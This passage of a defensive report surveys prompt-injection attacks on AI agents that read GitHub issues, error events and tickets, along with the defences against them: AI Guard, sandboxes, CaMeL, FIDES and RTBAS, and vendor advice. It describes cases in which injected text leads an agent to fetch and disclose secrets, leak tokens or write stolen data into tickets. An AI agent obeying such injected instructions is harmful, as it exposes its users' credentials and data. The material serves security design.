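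Datadog sells AI Guard, a service that uses automated evaluation. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, tested it on an agent that a user had asked to summarise a GitHub issue. The issue contained an instruction to fetch a secret and include it in the reply. AI Guard passed the user's request and the call to fetch the issue, then flagged the issue's text, the call to fetch the secret, the secret itself and the final answer. The six checks added just over 10 seconds in total.

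Matsuzaki turned blocking off to observe the whole attack, so the test covered detection but not blocking. The injected instruction was also quite obvious. Since other classifiers missed nearly all the injected text in logs, a company would need to test AI Guard on malicious instructions disguised as repair advice in data from its own systems before relying on it.

The test also shows that the possible checks depend on who runs the loop between the model and its tools. Matsuzaki ran the same attack on Amazon's managed service for agents, where Amazon runs that loop. Customers can check what a tool returns, but the checking code has no access to the conversation, so it can't determine whether the model should have requested a secret. A company that runs its own loop can check each call in context before carrying it out.

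A check on the model's tool calls won't catch commands that other parts of the agent run automatically. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for Claude Code that leaked a GitHub token while Claude Code was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to use the add-on, but it had already leaked the token.

**Restricted network access** can prevent both malicious downloads and data theft, depending on which sites are permitted. If npm's public registry is permitted, an agent can still download and run a package like Tenet's, although the package may then be unable to contact the attacker. A private registry of approved packages would prevent this, but developers would have to wait for new packages.

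A sandbox can restrict files as well as the network. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* is for agents that handle confidential security reports, which outsiders can send. The setup filters outgoing connections and, on Linux, makes only listed files visible to the agent's commands, so a command that looks for cloud credentials fails with "No such file or directory". GitHub's command-line program runs outside the sandbox and can use its token without letting the agent read it.

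Apache Magpie acknowledges that such a sandbox limits the exposure to the project's files but does not eliminate it. In Zenity's tests, it would have hidden the AWS credentials stored elsewhere on the computer but not the access token inside the repository. The agent might also be able to send that token out through the GitHub program, because that program needs network access to work.

### Designs that separate planning from untrusted text

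Read-only tools and sandboxes limit the damage after a model has followed the injected text. Other designs prevent the text from choosing the action in the first place. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns, four of which are especially relevant to error reports and tickets:

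- **Action-selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A support agent built this way could open a refund form but couldn't respond to what the form contained.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text. The text can affect what goes into a call, such as the wording of a reply, but it can't add a new call.
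- **Dual LLM:** one model has tools but never sees the untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the second model's answers along under variable names, without showing them to the first.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes text from the context window once the model no longer needs it, so it can't influence later steps.

The patterns limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend designing agents for particular tasks. They illustrate the trade-offs with case studies but do not measure how much work each pattern prevents the agent from doing.

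*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a working system that extends the dual-LLM idea. A planning model turns the user's request into a small program without access to any outside data. A second model extracts information from that data but can't call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy, which might forbid sending a value from a private file to an address that came from an email.

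In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of work such as email, banking and travel booking, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens. The loss of seven percentage points is small for such a strong restriction, but it may be larger in debugging. A user who wants to pay a bill can usually say what should happen, but a developer who asks for a fix often needs the agent to work that out from the error report, which CaMeL's planning model isn't allowed to read.

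Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't stop injected text from corrupting a summary if the program's actions stay the same, so a false diagnosis could still reach an engineer. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users may approve requests carelessly if the policies interrupt them too often.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) object that CaMeL trusts the user's request and that using two models reduces performance. That trust is a problem for tickets and logs because people paste them into requests. If Priya pasted the 20 lines of log into her request to an agent, CaMeL would treat the attempted usernames as part of her instructions.

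Other systems also label data by origin but differ from CaMeL in design. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes FIDES, which labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and can hide tool outputs behind variables. It also describes RTBAS, which uses models to work out which earlier text an action depends on. RTBAS prevented all the targeted attacks in AgentDojo with little loss of useful work, but according to the paper, an attacker can also target a model that assigns labels.

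### Applying the separation to an error report

A company could use this separation for the request "investigate this error and propose a fix". In the shop example, it might work as follows:

1. The developer selects the checkout error and types the request. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the event. It writes a program that fetches the event, extracts the details, opens the relevant source file, drafts a change, runs the tests and opens a pull request.
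2. The software fetches the event and labels all of it as untrusted, because anyone with the DSN could have forged it.
3. A reading model with no tools receives the event and fills in a form. It chooses the type of exception and the type of bad input from fixed lists, and adds a file name and line number. In this case it selects "text where a number belongs". The software rejects any answer that isn't on the lists, or any file that isn't in the repository.
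4. A coding model receives the form and the source file, but not the event. It drafts a check that asks the customer for digits.
5. The software runs the tests in a sandbox that contains no credentials and has no network access.
6. The software opens a pull request and notes that the location and type of fault came from an untrusted event. The developer reviews the change and decides whether to merge it.

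Tenet's fake "Resolution" would stop at the reading model, because the form has no space for a command. The advice to downgrade MySQL would stop there too. The form is stricter than CaMeL requires, since CaMeL can let the reading model return free text and then control where that text goes.

An attacker could still exploit answers that the form allows. For example, a forged event could point to the password-checking code and report that it rejects valid input. The coding model might then propose a weaker check, so the developer's review in the last step is still necessary.

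The form also makes some bugs harder to fix. The option "Text where a number belongs" is enough to repair the quantity box, but a bug caused by one unusual character might not fit any option. A free-text answer would help with that bug and would also give an attacker a way to reach the coding model, though that model has no tools.

The fixed program is another drawback. If the first file doesn't contain the fault, the program has to stop and prompt the developer, whereas an ordinary agent would look elsewhere. This would be a minor annoyance in the shop but a serious handicap for an operations agent that decides what to check next after each result.

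### Vendors' advice and agent-jackstop

Of the four monitoring and ticketing vendors, Datadog offers the most detailed advice. Levine and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to the tools it needs, using sandboxes, and requiring human approval for actions with significant consequences. They also recommend that the service receiving a request enforce its own permissions, even if another check has already approved the call.

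Matsuzaki suggests that companies new to AI Guard first check tool output and final answers, then add checks on the user's request and on tool calls. This order suits an agent that might reveal a secret in its reply, but is less suitable for one that can run commands. The command in Tenet's Datadog attack would do its damage before the final answer, so if the check on tool output missed the injected text, no other check would examine the command in time.

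Sentry's security notes and its reported referral to model vendors' middleware give customers little guidance on injected text in a tool's output.

PagerDuty's MCP server, released in 2025, offered only read tools unless the customer enabled writing. This default prevents an agent from changing incidents through that server, but the customer may have connected other tools that let the agent make changes elsewhere.

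Atlassian advises customers who use its MCP server to grant as little access as possible, review high-impact changes and monitor the audit logs. In Cato's demonstration, the agent stole data by writing it in a ticket, which few people would consider a high-impact change. A company that follows Atlassian's advice should therefore count any reply visible to outsiders as a high-impact change.

Tenet offers agent-jackstop, a free set of restrictions for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Callahan, its main control blocks all network destinations except those on a permitted list. This should block malicious package downloads and keep stolen secrets from being sent out. The tool also requires a person to approve every command, prevents commands from reading folders that usually contain credentials, and instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. Developers can install it themselves,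 or a company can apply it to all the machines it manages.

Unlike the network, approval and file restrictions, the instruction to distrust tool output depends on the model recognising an attack. A similar instruction reportedly failed to stop Agentjacking. Neither Callahan nor SC Media reports a test of agent-jackstop against Tenet's attacks. Both describe the approval rule as applying to commands, so a customer with a Cloudflare connection should check whether it also covers changes made through MCP tools.

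Callahan notes that agent-jackstop doesn't cover every agent that uses MCP, and that it limits the damage without eliminating prompt injection. Tenet, which sells software that monitors agents and stops them before they do harm, told SC Media that this kind of software is the real fix and that sandboxes and better instructions "are not enough." That may be right for an agent with broad permissions, but a company can narrow those permissions without buying anything, for example by removing an agent's permission to change DNS records.
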